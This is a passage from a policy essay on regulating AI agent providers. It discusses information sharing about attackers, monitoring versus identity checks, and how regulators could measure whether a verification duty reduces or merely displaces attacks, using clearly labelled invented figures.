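A thief banned by one provider can try another, much as some owners of illegal pharmacy sites changed registrars. Providers could make this harder by telling each other about stolen keys, malicious code and payment methods linked to attacks. By sharing this information, they could also find operations spread too thinly for any one provider to notice. If an attacker divides 10,000 similar requests equally among five providers, each sees only 2,000.

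In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan suggests pooling anonymised information about agents' behaviour to find signs of large-scale failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement between leading AI companies. Chan expects competition to make companies share less than they should, which is one reason he sees a stronger case for government involvement in information sharing than in most other agent infrastructure.

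A host that sells secrecy won't join a sharing arrangement, but victims of attacks launched from it can still report the addresses the attacks came from. Investigators may then learn which hosts attract attackers, even if they can't identify the customers. The reports should describe conduct and technical evidence, not suspicions about named people.

A legislature could also require platforms to monitor behaviour without requiring users' names. The dissident who fears a leak would then have less reason to leave, though some users would still object to a company reading their requests. In the earlier invented example, an identity duty cut the average harm per dangerous user from 10 units to 7.5 if 30 per cent moved elsewhere, but raised it to 10.8 if 60 per cent did. If better monitoring alone cut the harm to 8 units for each user who stayed, and drove away only 10 per cent, who did 15 units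 each, the average would be 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 15 = 8.7. Under these assumptions, monitoring does worse than the identity duty if few people would leave to avoid being identified, and better if many would.

Monitoring works best at companies that can read an agent's requests. Heim and colleagues think a host could use billing and basic technical data to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Those data would reveal an enormous training run, but a thief's agent and a shop owner's would look much the same. Monitoring also leaves police with weaker evidence afterwards than identity checks do, and it can block defenders, as it did at Hugging Face. So it is a reasonable substitute for identity checks on ordinary accounts, but a poor one for customers who want tools built for attack.

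### How a regulator could detect displacement

Records from the companies under a duty can't show whether harm has fallen or moved. A regulator would need to start measuring before it announced the duty, since spammers seem to have begun abandoning .cn names before the new rules became public. It would also need to count attacks by where they came from. These invented figures show why:

| Attacks per month traced to | Before the duty | After the duty |
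|---|---|---|
| Covered hosts | 600 | 400 |
| Uncovered hosts | 300 | 420 |
| No identifiable host | 100 | 130 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 |

Attacks fell by a third at covered hosts but by only 5 per cent in total, because the increase elsewhere was three-quarters as large as the fall at covered hosts. A regulator that looked only at covered hosts would miss that increase. The regulator should also record victims' losses, because fewer attacks could do more damage. It should pay particular attention to attacks with no identifiable host, since some may come from people running models on their own machines.

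Some of this information could come from the AI companies. Hadfield and colleagues propose "model deployment cards", regular reports on how released models behave in use. Companies could publish them every quarter, with figures on misuse, attempts to bypass safeguards and incidents reported to police, and give more sensitive data only to regulators or auditors. Chan suggests that statistical agencies collect figures on how many people in each sector use agents, which would help a regulator tell whether a rise in crime reflects more crime per user or more users. Companies can't report on customers who have left, so the regulator would also need surveys of former users and reports from victims.

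Providers should measure exclusion separately, by reporting how many people they refused, how many failed a check, how many abandoned it and how many regained access on appeal. They should break these figures down by nationality, type of document and size of business. A high failure rate among people with refugee papers would suggest a badly designed check. If many people abandoned the check before submitting anything, avoidance would be more likely, although some may not have had the right document to hand.

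A phased start would help separate the effect of the duty from other changes, such as a price rise or a rival's new model, which would affect both groups equally. Each provider could randomly choose half of its existing accounts to verify in the first three months and leave the other half until later. If 9 per cent of the first half left in that time and 4 per cent of the second half did, the check drove away about 5 per cent of accounts. The regulator could make the same comparison among accounts the provider had already flagged for suspicious behaviour. New accounts would have to verify from the first day, or a thief in the first half could avoid the check by opening another account.

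Phasing the duty in by provider would be simpler to run, but the results would be harder to interpret. Suppose two groups of providers each host 300 attacks a month, and the duty starts with the first group. If 60 attacks move to the second group, the totals become 240 and 360. The gap of 120 could be mistaken for a large reduction in attacks, although there are still 600 overall.

Finally, the law should include a review date and define what would count as failure. The review should come early, because open-weight models catch up with closed ones in months. A legislature could let the duty lapse after two years unless total losses were below the baseline prediction and wrongful refusals had stayed below a stated level. It should set both figures before the duty begins, because afterwards the regulator and the companies will each want figures that favour them.
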